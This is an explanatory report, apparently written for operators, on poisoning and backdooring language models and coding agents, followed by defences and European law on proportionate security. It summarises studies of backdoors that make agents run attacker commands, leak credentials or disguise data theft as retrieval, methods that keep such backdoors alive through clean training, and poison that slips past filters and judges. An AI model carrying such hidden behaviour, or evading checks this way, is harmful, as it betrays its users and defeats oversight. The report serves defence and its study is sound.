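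The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that the victim's request might contain, here a file path that included a particular company's name.

The figures below show the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

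| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Later training barely affected the backdoor with the ordinary trigger. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples and 92.7% at the end of training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They did about as well as clean models on standard tests.

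Allowing 32 tries makes the rates higher than they would be for a single request. A rate of 92.7% within 32 tries would mean about 8% per try if every prompt were equally vulnerable, but about 93% if the agent always issued the command on some prompts and never on others. Hu and colleagues chose the measure because an attacker may get many chances and need only one success, which makes sense for a widely used agent. It is less informative about the risk to a user who makes one request.

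The results also depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the poison. The table shows the more effective of two designs. With the other design, the largest model's rates were 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and zero for the rare string. The rare-string result in the table varied a lot between training runs. The average across three runs was 10.5%, but one run reached 20.0%, so the other two averaged less than 6%.

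At 0.1%, the poison amounted to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare string, using a single run for each. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the largest model issued the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents the figure was 0.8%, and the researchers attribute the lower rate with more poison to noise. These smaller amounts produced a much weaker attack than 500,000 documents did.

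No experiment here achieved both Souly and colleagues' 250 documents and Hu and colleagues' 92.7%, so it would be wrong to combine the two figures. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, an attacker would have to try about 380 million pages and post on about 13 million of them to get 500,000 documents into a dataset. The third step of the dilution argument, that outsiders can't plant enough documents, looks weak if an attacker needs a few hundred but is much stronger if the attacker needs half a million.

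### Why model size had opposite effects

Hu and colleagues found that a planted command became stronger as models grew, while Graf and colleagues found that a planted preference became weaker. Both findings can be right because the studies differ, most obviously in the planted behaviour. Clean fine-tuning data is unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger, so training on it should do little to remove the command. A preference between two companies can appear in ordinary answers, and training a model to be a balanced assistant may push that preference back towards neutral.

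Some of the difference could also come from how researchers measured success. A weak tendency to issue a command can produce a high score if one success in 32 tries is enough, while a weak preference averaged over all the test questions produces a low one.

Neither team varied the data as Souly and colleagues did. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger models were trained on no more clean text than the smaller ones. Their results show that larger models learned or kept the backdoor better, but not whether more clean data would weaken it. Graf and colleagues increased the data with model size and kept the poison's share constant, so their larger models were trained on more clean text and more poison.

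A better test would plant both behaviours in the same family of models. Researchers would keep the number of poisoned documents constant while increasing the model's size and the amount of clean data, then give every model the same later training and measure success on single tries. If the command still grew stronger and the preference still faded, the type of behaviour would be the likely explanation. If both grew stronger or both faded, the original difference probably came from the training or the measurements.

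The test would also need larger models. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the models they tested, but the largest of those had only 4 billion parameters. Many developers also train on more high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the effect of this stage on poison is unknown. For now, an assessor should not rely on later training to remove a backdoor, but a general slant from a modest amount of poison seems less likely to last.

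### Poison in the later stages of training

Fine-tuning data is usually harder for outsiders to reach than pretraining data, but it may be easier for an insider or a dishonest data supplier. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker poisons more than one of the later training stages. The researchers' backdoor made models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests.

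The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusing such requests. Poisoning 90 of them (2%) made the attack work more than 90% of the time. Further training on clean human-preference data then reduced the success rate to nearly zero. A developer who tested the finished model would reasonably conclude that the problem was gone.

The attack worked again when the preference data was also poisoned. In one type of preference training, where the model learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave a 100% success rate on the smallest model. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%, so poisoning the refusal examples helped but was not essential.

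The combination mattered more in another type of preference training, which first trains a separate model to score answers. Neither source of poison worked alone. Together they worked on the larger models but not on the smallest.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing each stage separately underestimates the danger. Their evidence supports this for a single attacker who can poison both datasets with the same trigger, such as a company that supplies both. It is weaker for unrelated attackers, because the later poison dominated when the two stages used different triggers. A clean round of preference training between two poisoned stages largely blocked the earlier backdoor, so one trustworthy stage can help even when others are poisoned.

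### Backdoors in downloaded models

An attacker who publishes a model controls all of its training up to publication, so they don't need to get anything past a developer's filters. They only have to persuade somebody to download the model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, examined what happens when a developer downloads a backdoored model and trains it further on clean software-engineering tasks. The backdoor made the model send passwords and other credentials to an attacker.

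Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked on every triggered test. After clean fine-tuning, it worked on 8% of tests for a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% for a 30-billion-parameter model. After the reinforcement learning that followed, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively. These are success rates for a single try, so even the lower ones could matter if an agent encounters the trigger often.

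An attacker who expects the developer to train the model can make the backdoor harder to remove. When Zhan and colleagues did this before releasing the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor still worked on 76% of tests after the developer's training. Clean training therefore weakens a backdoor far less when the attacker has prepared for it.

Planting the backdoor also made the model visibly worse in some cases. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks before Zhan and colleagues tampered with it and 6.7% afterwards. A developer who compared the downloaded copy's results with the original model's would probably have noticed the drop.

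Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) show in *Kerkoporta* that an attacker can sometimes repair the damage that poisoning does to a model's performance. The researchers, from Microsoft and Northeastern University, put backdoors into coding models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. When triggered, the models could delete a user's files, leak the user's commands or let an attacker connect to the computer. Poisoned fine-tuning reduced the smaller model's score on one coding test from 31.0% to 24.1%. Further training on clean tasks raised it to 35.6%, above the original score, while the backdoor's success rate rose slightly to 96.2%.

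The repair was less successful for the larger model. Its score on the same test fell from 40.9% to 35.8% and recovered only to 36.5%. Syros and colleagues point out that much of the gap came from the model running out of time, and that when they excluded those cases, it scored higher than the original. But an operator needs the model to finish the job, so the lower score would still be a useful warning.

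These attacks needed a lot of poisoned data. Syros and colleagues started with about 2,400 clean examples and tested the finished models on five software projects that had not appeared in training. The attack never succeeded on those projects with up to one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, but it succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time with one for every two. An attacker who controls all the training can easily use that many poisoned examples, but one who slips them into another organisation's dataset probably cannot.

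The failure at lower rates also suggests that the figure of 250 does not hold for every attack. In this experiment, one poisoned example for every ten clean ones comes to about 240 poisoned examples. That is almost as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, but it was not enough to make an agent reliably run a command in unfamiliar software.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft's security teams, also discuss in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and model files can let an attacker run code through coding agents. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*.

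Attackers can also tamper with a model's weights directly, without using poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes research in which editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, gave a capable agent a hidden malicious behaviour. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could identify the unusual edits, so defenders who have the model file may be able to detect this kind of tampering.

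An even simpler way to distribute a harmful model is to put malware in the model package. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this is often more reliable than a learned backdoor. The malware can act as soon as somebody loads the model, without waiting for a trigger. An operator that downloads models should therefore check for unsafe files before spending heavily on a search for backdoors.

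### From the laboratory to deployed systems

In all of these experiments, researchers poisoned models under their own control. Graf and colleagues simulated their comments on saved web pages. Hu and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data, then carried the backdoor through to a working agent. Together, the two teams covered most of the steps from a public web page to a harmful action, but nobody in these studies took a single attack through all of them.

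Successful data poisoning is much harder to establish outside experiments. An investigator would have to find the poison in the training data and show that it caused the model's behaviour, ideally by comparing the model with one trained without the poison. Commercial developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot do this. Tay and the Pravda network are therefore still only possible cases.

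Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft, which studied the weight-editing attack, had not seen anyone use it outside research. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, since a good backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. It also covers only this technique, not poisoned training data.

Most attackers would probably choose a method other than data poisoning. Someone who plants poison on the web cannot be sure which developer will collect it, and may wait months for a model that uses it. With prompt injection, an attacker can learn within minutes whether the attack worked. A backdoor with a rare trigger also requires the attacker to put that trigger where the model will read it, and someone with that access could try indirect prompt injection immediately. The backdoor's main advantage is that the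 triggering text need not contain an instruction that a detector could find.

These drawbacks matter less to a well-funded group with a long-term aim, especially if it can use a trigger that appears naturally in the victim's work. They also matter less to an insider who supplies fine-tuning data or to someone who publishes a model. An assessor should therefore estimate the likelihood of an attack by each route separately, because a single score for "data poisoning" would average attacks with very different requirements.

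The harm also depends on what the deployed system can do. If the council's housing chatbot had the gibberish backdoor and no tools, a person who knew the trigger could do little more than spoil their own conversation. If the same model ran commands on a council server, a different backdoor could expose every tenant's records. The experiments give good reason to take the second case seriously, although they don't measure how likely someone is to attempt it.

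## How operators can defend against poisoned data

Several defences against poisoning are cheap and also catch ordinary mistakes, so an operator can use them without knowing how likely a poisoning attempt is. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the defences by whether they act before, during or after training. An operator also has to protect documents that are not used in training, and limit the damage if a poisoned model passes every check.

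### Choosing sources

The simplest defence is to avoid sources that strangers can write to. If the council's housing chatbot answers only from council pages, nobody can poison its answers by publishing a website. If the council fine-tunes on replies written by its own staff, anonymous visitors can't tamper with that data either. The drawback is that the chatbot can't answer questions about anything the council hasn't written down.

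*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations not to use web-crawled data if they lack the resources to check it. Developers who do use it could rely on consensus, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes poisoning more expensive, but one owner can run many websites, so a network like Pravda could meet the test by repeating a claim across its own sites.

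### Hashes, signatures and provenance

Even a trusted source can be hacked, and data can change on its way to the operator. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, reveals such changes because altering a single character produces a different hash. However, an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash can still avoid detection. To prevent this, the publisher can create a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

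Suppose the council buys labelled messages for its scam filter from the firm with the dishonest employee. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Day | Event | Hash of the file | Council's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The employee adds 40 scam invoices containing "heron" and labels them genuine | Not yet computed | None |
| Tuesday | The firm signs the finished file | 7f3a | None |
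| Wednesday | The council downloads the file | 7f3a | Pass |
| Thursday | An intruder changes one label in the council's copy | c21e | Fail |

The check catches Thursday's intruder but misses Monday's 40 poisoned invoices, because they were already in the file when the firm signed it. The signature proves only that the council has the file the firm signed, not that the firm's data was clean. ASD's ACSC gives the same warning in guidance on AI supply chains issued with seven partner agencies in October 2025.

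Hashes work well against attackers who buy expired web addresses that a dataset points to. The NSA estimates that buying enough of these addresses to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 in some cases. If the dataset's curator records a hash for each item, developers can discard anything that no longer matches, though they will also lose pages whose owners only corrected a spelling mistake. Hashes can't help with freshly crawled pages, because there is no earlier version to compare them with.

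Provenance records go further by showing where each item came from and who has changed it. The NSA recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, with each revision signed by whoever made it. With such a ledger, once somebody noticed one of the 40 poisoned invoices, the council could have found everything else that employee had labelled without rereading 10,000 messages. The ledger would not have revealed the poisoning by itself. Keeping a ledger takes some discipline, and reconstructing one afterwards is very hard.

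### Controlling and reviewing changes

Access controls, which limit who can change data, are the main defence against retrieval poisoning, since a chatbot that answers from the council's website is only as secure as the council's publishing system. If a second person must approve each change, an attacker with one stolen password can't put a fraudster's phone number on the payments page. Approval also delays urgent corrections, so the council could require it only where a false statement would do serious harm, such as on pages with payment details or eligibility rules.

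ASD's ACSC recommends that organisations quarantine data from outside. The organisation keeps new data on an isolated system, scans it for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and moves it to internal systems only if it passes. Quarantine protects well against malware, but it stops poisoned data only if the scan detects the poisoning.

The NSA says user feedback needs the same care as any other training data, but a system that retrains on ratings every night leaves no time for anyone to check them. An operator could hold the ratings for a week, have someone read a sample, and limit how many examples each account contributes. If a backdoor needed 250 examples, as Souly and colleagues found for a simple one, a limit of five per account would force the attacker to run 50 accounts, which would be a nuisance for one person but easy for an organised group.

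### Filtering and Phantom Transfer

Filters look for examples that differ from the rest of the data, by counting unusual words, comparing embeddings or using a language model to judge each example. They all depend on the poisoned examples differing from clean ones in some way the filter can detect.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created fine-tuning data in which the poison is almost invisible. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give concise answers to everyday requests from a standard set of 52,000. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which a language model detected any positive sentiment towards it. In one of the surviving UK examples, the request is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit and the answer is "59°".

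The researchers fine-tuned four main student models on such data: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemma 3 12B, and the open model OLMo 2 13B. The targets were Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the UK. The researchers then gave the students 50 versions of "Name your favourite..." and counted how often they named the target. Most students trained on the poisoned answers named it often, while those trained on clean answers almost never did.

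Draganov and colleagues then tested eleven defences that act on the data:

- **A control:** removing 10% of the examples at random, for comparison.
- **Two word-frequency filters:** one used ordinary data as its reference, and the other a clean version of the same dataset.
- **Two language-model judges:** one had to work out what looked suspicious, and the other received a full description of the attack and its target.
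- **Paraphrasing:** another model rewrote every answer.
- **Four statistical methods:** these looked for unusual patterns in the examples' embeddings.
- **A classifier:** the researchers trained it on real samples of the poison, which no ordinary defender would have.

The word-frequency filters and the judges each flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples for any target, roughly the share that such filters wrongly flag in clean data. The table shows how often students named the target after three of the treatments.

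| Student and target | 10% removed at random | Judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
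| GPT-4.1 mini, UK | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call even the best of these reductions marginal, which slightly understates the effect of paraphrasing. It cut the rate by more than half in four of the eight cases. But the rate rose in one case, and a defender could not know in advance which result to expect. On GPT-4.1 mini, the four statistical methods left rates between 30% and 82%. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the rates for the other three preferences at 34% or more.

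Nobody yet knows exactly what carries the preference, but the few UK examples that the informed judge removed may provide a clue. One listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party, and the paraphrasing model changed this to "trash bags". The researchers suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate subtle habits of wording with particular subjects. Thousands of answers could then together produce a preference that can't be seen in any one of them.

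Phantom Transfer has important limits as an attack. The datasets in the main experiments contained only poisoned examples. When the researchers mixed in clean ones, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The strength of the effect was also unpredictable. In tests on three other student models, the rate for Reagan ranged from 6% to 96%. A company that supplies an entire fine-tuning dataset could plausibly carry out this attack, but an outsider who contributes a few hundred examples to a large dataset probably could not.

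Examining the trained model had mixed success. Asking direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" raised suspicion in every evaluation of the ordinary pro-Reagan models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the two. The researchers also used half-poisoned data to train a backdoored student that favoured Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned. Direct questions worked much less well on this model, and the backdoor survived both paraphrasing and the informed judge.

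The same researchers showed that filters do stop cruder attacks. In a dataset where the unusual word "BadMagick" triggered a backdoor, a word-frequency filter flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. A judge given no information about the attack also flagged every poisoned example, along with 6% of the clean ones. In another test, a judge given the attacker's code removed all 1,035 examples with hidden messages and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. Crude attacks take much less skill, so a filter that catches them is well worth running. The main drawbacks are the computing time and the loss of some good data.

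The NSA also suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned data. This would probably help against a hidden preference, since the attack in Phantom Transfer depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. It would do little against a rare-word backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues studied, which depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

### Testing the trained model

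Operators can also check for poisoning after training. ASD's ACSC recommends testing a model's performance before use and at intervals afterwards, with reference data that the organisation has protected from tampering. These tests can catch general degradation and crude backdoors, but *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports backdoored tool-using models that lost less than 1% on an ordinary benchmark.

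When a system's performance does change, the operator needs to tell poisoning from drift. The NSA's rule is that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong in both directions. One of the NSA's examples of drift is a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, which would affect results suddenly. An attacker can also add poisoned data slowly, and a backdoor may change nothing until someone uses the trigger. Sudden change is therefore a good reason to investigate, and gradual change is a reason to check the source of recent data before retraining on it.

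Several research groups have built scanners that search for backdoors directly. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one from Microsoft that relies on models' tendency to memorise the data used to poison them. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs using different sampling settings. These often include fragments of training examples.
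2. It extracts strings of text that keep recurring.
3. It tests whether adding each string to ordinary prompts changes the model's internal activity as a trigger would. For example, the model may process the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output may become unusually predictable.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

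The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is also consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

These rates give a rough estimate of how much a clean scan lowers the risk. Suppose one in 100 downloadable models had a fixed-response backdoor (an invented figure). The scanner misses about 12% of them, so after a clean scan the chance would fall to about one in 800. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, scanning 100 models would produce about five false alarms for one real backdoor, and the operator would need someone able to investigate them.

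A clean scan is much weaker evidence against other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it is not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that a trigger defined by topic is much harder to extract than a fixed phrase.

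A defender can also try many possible triggers and see which cause bad behaviour. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test such searches. In the main test, they tried about 24,000 random vocabulary items and the real trigger on each model. The real trigger had the strongest effect in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Because the researchers put the real trigger on the list, this result shows whether a defender would recognise a trigger after trying it, but is little evidence of whether they could find a long phrase that isn't on the list. Three more sophisticated search methods never found the trigger.

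False leads were also a serious problem. On one poisoned safety classifier, 97% of the random items changed the model's verdict. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious, and an operator would have good reason to reject it even without knowing the trigger.

Some methods examine a model's weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes one that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. The method compares the suspect model with the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of the original. An attacker who knew about the method could hide the trigger from it during training without weakening the backdoor.

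An operator that rents a model usually can't use these methods, because they need the model's files. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that needs only text, in which the tester repeatedly feeds the model's output back to it as the next input. Across six fine-tuned models, 2.16% of rounds revealed a trigger, while 0.17% of rounds on clean models gave false alarms. The method found no trigger in one of the six.

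The American intelligence research agency IARPA funded work on this problem for several years. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that analysing a model's weights becomes much less effective on large models, while searching for triggers works better but needs far more computing. Reese and colleagues also found that models can develop trigger-like weaknesses without an attacker, from misleading patterns in their training data, so an alarm doesn't prove an attack. Scanning a downloaded model is still sensible if the operator can afford it, but a clean result is not a reason to give the model more power.

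### Limiting what a compromised model can do

Restricting a model's permissions helps even when every earlier defence has failed, however the model was compromised. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that learned to send out data when the date in its instructions was in 2026. An operator who tested it with a 2025 date would have seen nothing wrong. But if ordinary software around the agent let it contact only approved addresses, any attempt to send data elsewhere would fail, whatever the date.

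The check has to examine what the agent is trying to do. *SilentCall* notes that off-the-shelf guardrail products failed to stop a similar attack, in which the agent disguised data theft as routine document retrieval. A list of approved destinations would block such a theft, unless the attacker could read data sent to one of them.

Limiting a chatbot's permissions doesn't stop it from giving false or slanted answers. An operator can reduce that risk by taking critical facts from a checked database instead of letting the model generate them, or by having a person approve important answers. Both measures add work and make the chatbot slower or less flexible.

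### Going back to a clean version

An operator that finds poisoned data needs a clean version to restore. Restoring an old page is easy. Restoring an earlier fine-tuned model is possible only if the operator kept one, and doing so discards any legitimate improvements made since. Backups don't help if they all date from after the attack, which is another reason to keep a provenance ledger.

Trying to repair the poisoned model is much riskier, so an operator that has a clean version should use it. ASD's ACSC suggests that pruning, which means deleting some of a model's weights, can reduce some poisoning. Hughes and colleagues found that the effect of pruning depended on the backdoor. When they removed half of one type of component, the success rate of a backdoor that disabled refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge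 test. When they pruned 90% of the weights, the success rate of a backdoor that made answers negative rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the models' general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

### What each kind of operator can do

An operator that buys access to a model can't inspect the pretraining data, but it can ask the supplier for evidence. The NSA recommends a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised data. This is a weak promise, since a supplier that never looked for compromised data could sign it honestly. It would be more useful to ask what poison the supplier planted to test its filters and how much of it the filters caught, though Phantom Transfer shows that a filter can catch all of one kind and almost none of another. ASD's ACSC also recommends an AI bill of materials,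 a list of a system's components and data sources. A buyer can use it to spot sources it distrusts, but not to confirm that the others are clean.

A contract can require the supplier to report incidents, announce changes and keep an older version available. ASD's ACSC also suggests including audit rights, although a small council may have little chance of getting them from a large AI company. These terms give the operator information and perhaps compensation, but they cannot detect a backdoor.

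Restricting a model's permissions is the best substitute for inspecting its training data when the danger is a harmful action. If the model can't reach tenants' records, the council doesn't need to know whether the training data contained a command to steal them. To guard against false or slanted answers, the council has to rely on the supplier's evidence and its own tests.

An operator that downloads an open-weight model can also verify the publisher's signature, choose a file format that can't run code, compare the model's performance with published results and run a backdoor scanner. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping a registry of the exact versions that have passed such checks, so that nobody later installs an unchecked copy.

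An operator that fine-tunes a model controls the new data, so it can apply every defence described above to that data. It should also split the work between several suppliers. This limits the percentage of the data that any one of them can poison, which should weaken an attack like Phantom Transfer. Using a different firm for preference data makes it harder for one attacker to poison both stages of training. But the fine-tuned model still inherits any backdoor in the model it started from.

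An operator that only supplies documents has the easiest part to defend, because people can read the documents and correct them at once. Besides approving changes to important pages, it can record the correct answers to questions where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the phone number for payments, and have software put those questions to the chatbot every morning. If an answer no longer matches, somebody can check the page before many tenants have called the wrong number.

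## What makes a defence proportionate

A defence is proportionate if the risk it removes, to other people as well as to the operator, justifies its cost and the burden it creates. The council can ask its chatbot for the payments phone number every morning at almost no cost, so this check needs little justification. Requiring a second person to approve every edit to the council's website would also help to protect the number, but it would delay many harmless corrections.

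### Cheap, lawful, state of the art and proportionate

A defence can be cheap without being proportionate. Suppose the council wants to protect the conversations that its housing chatbot stores. The cheapest defence is a notice asking tenants not to type their addresses, which costs almost nothing. But tenants have to give an address to report a leak in their home, so the notice would remove very little risk.

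Meeting the legal minimum is sometimes enough, because data protection law already requires proportionate security for personal data such as these conversations. But that law doesn't cover harms that don't involve personal data. For example, tenants could lose their rent money if somebody puts a fraudster's phone number on the payments page.

The state of the art, meaning the best methods currently available, can be more than a system needs or too weak to protect it. Using two models to keep hostile text away from powerful tools is among the strongest defences against prompt injection, but it would be wasted on a chatbot that has no tools and answers only from public pages. For AI systems that can create sexual images of people without their consent, a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) treats safeguards as adequate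 if they both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

Safety regulation often uses a stricter standard called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator keeps reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a defence costs £30,000 a year and prevents £20,000 of expected harm. It would fail a simple comparison of costs and benefits, but ALARP would probably require it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. ALARP makes sense for the gravest risks, such as a violent former partner finding a tenant, but the simple comparison is enough for the risk of an embarrassing screenshot.

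### What three European laws require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers personal data, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. NIS2, an EU directive, covers organisations that it classes as essential or important, including many cloud companies. The security rules in the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, cover only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

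| Law | Core of the test | Factors it names | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | "a level of security appropriate to the risk" | State of the art; cost; nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing; likelihood and severity | Risks to people's rights and freedoms |
| NIS2, Article 21 | "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational and organisational measures" | State of the art; relevant standards; cost; exposure; the organisation's size; likelihood and severity | Effects on users and other services; social and economic impact |
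| AI Act, Article 15 | Security solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | Circumstances and risks only | Not spelled out in this article |

Under the first two laws, the state of the art and cost are factors to weigh. An organisation therefore need not always buy the best defence, but it can't excuse a serious weakness just because the repair was expensive. NIS2 also takes account of the organisation's size, which Article 32 of the GDPR doesn't mention. A small charity and a large bank that hold equally sensitive conversations therefore face much the same test under the GDPR, although the charity may find it much harder to meet.

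NIS2 combines its proportionality test with a list of ten minimum measures, including backups, supply-chain security and staff training. Article 15 of the AI Act is the only one of the three provisions that mentions data poisoning. It requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning "where appropriate", so a developer still has to judge how much is enough. The article doesn't mention cost, but "appropriate" seems to allow developers to consider it.

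Teichmann argues in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act's rules for high-risk systems amount to a requirement to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). On this reading, developers must keep reducing risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and nobody should deploy a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable even with state-of-the-art safeguards. This is a sensible way to handle grave harms, but it is an interpretation, and Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of security.

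Most public chatbots probably fall outside the high-risk class. Users of a chatbot that explains housing benefit rules would normally have to be told that they are talking to a machine. An AI system that decides who qualifies for the benefit would probably be high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public services.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as welfare eligibility, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. But developers and operators of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the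 design hasn't changed.

One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the official technical standards that developers can follow to be presumed compliant. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management rather than cyber-security.

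### Baseline controls

A baseline control is a defence that every system of a given type must have, whatever its risk score. For example, the council shouldn't need to estimate how likely an attack is before deciding to check who owns a conversation. Baselines are useful for controls that are cheap, work against many kinds of attack and are easy to forget.

The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice of January 2025 is a baseline for AI systems. It has 13 principles grouped into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle contains numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the code, "should" marks a recommendation and "may" marks something that is possible.

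The code became the basis for a European standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw conflicting standards. Hall says in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that organisations can refer to it in purchasing and supplier requirements. For a small council, citing the standard in a contract is probably easier than writing its own security terms. But following EN 304 223 gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the only harmonised standard published so far is a different one.

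Both documents assign duties to developers, "system operators" and "data custodians". Data custodians are the people who control permission to use data and keep it accurate. The council operates the housing chatbot and is the data custodian for the tenancy records. The examples below come from EN 304 223, and the UK code contains the same duties.

| What the standard requires ("shall") | Who | Related recommendation ("should") |
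|---|---|---|
| Assess security risks when deciding whether to create a system | Developers and operators | None |
| Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Developers and operators | None |
| Document where public training data came from | Developers | Record the web address and the date of collection |
| Check that a system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data | Data custodians | None |
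| Test the system before deployment | Operators, with developers' support | Use independent testers |
| Plan for recovery from attacks on AI systems | Operators | Make sure that a known good version can be restored |
| Log what the system and its users do | Operators | Analyse the logs |

The last two rows show why an operator shouldn't stop at the requirements. It could meet them by writing a recovery plan without keeping a clean version to restore, and by storing logs that nobody reads. Supporting users and other affected people during and after an incident is also only a recommendation. An operator could reasonably include keeping a clean version, reviewing logs and providing this support in its own baseline.

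The baseline is deliberately flexible. In Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously for a high-risk system to once a year for a low-risk one. Organisations can also meet the provisions in ways the guide doesn't describe. This lets a small shop and a hospital use the same code, but two organisations can both claim to follow it while doing very different amounts of work.

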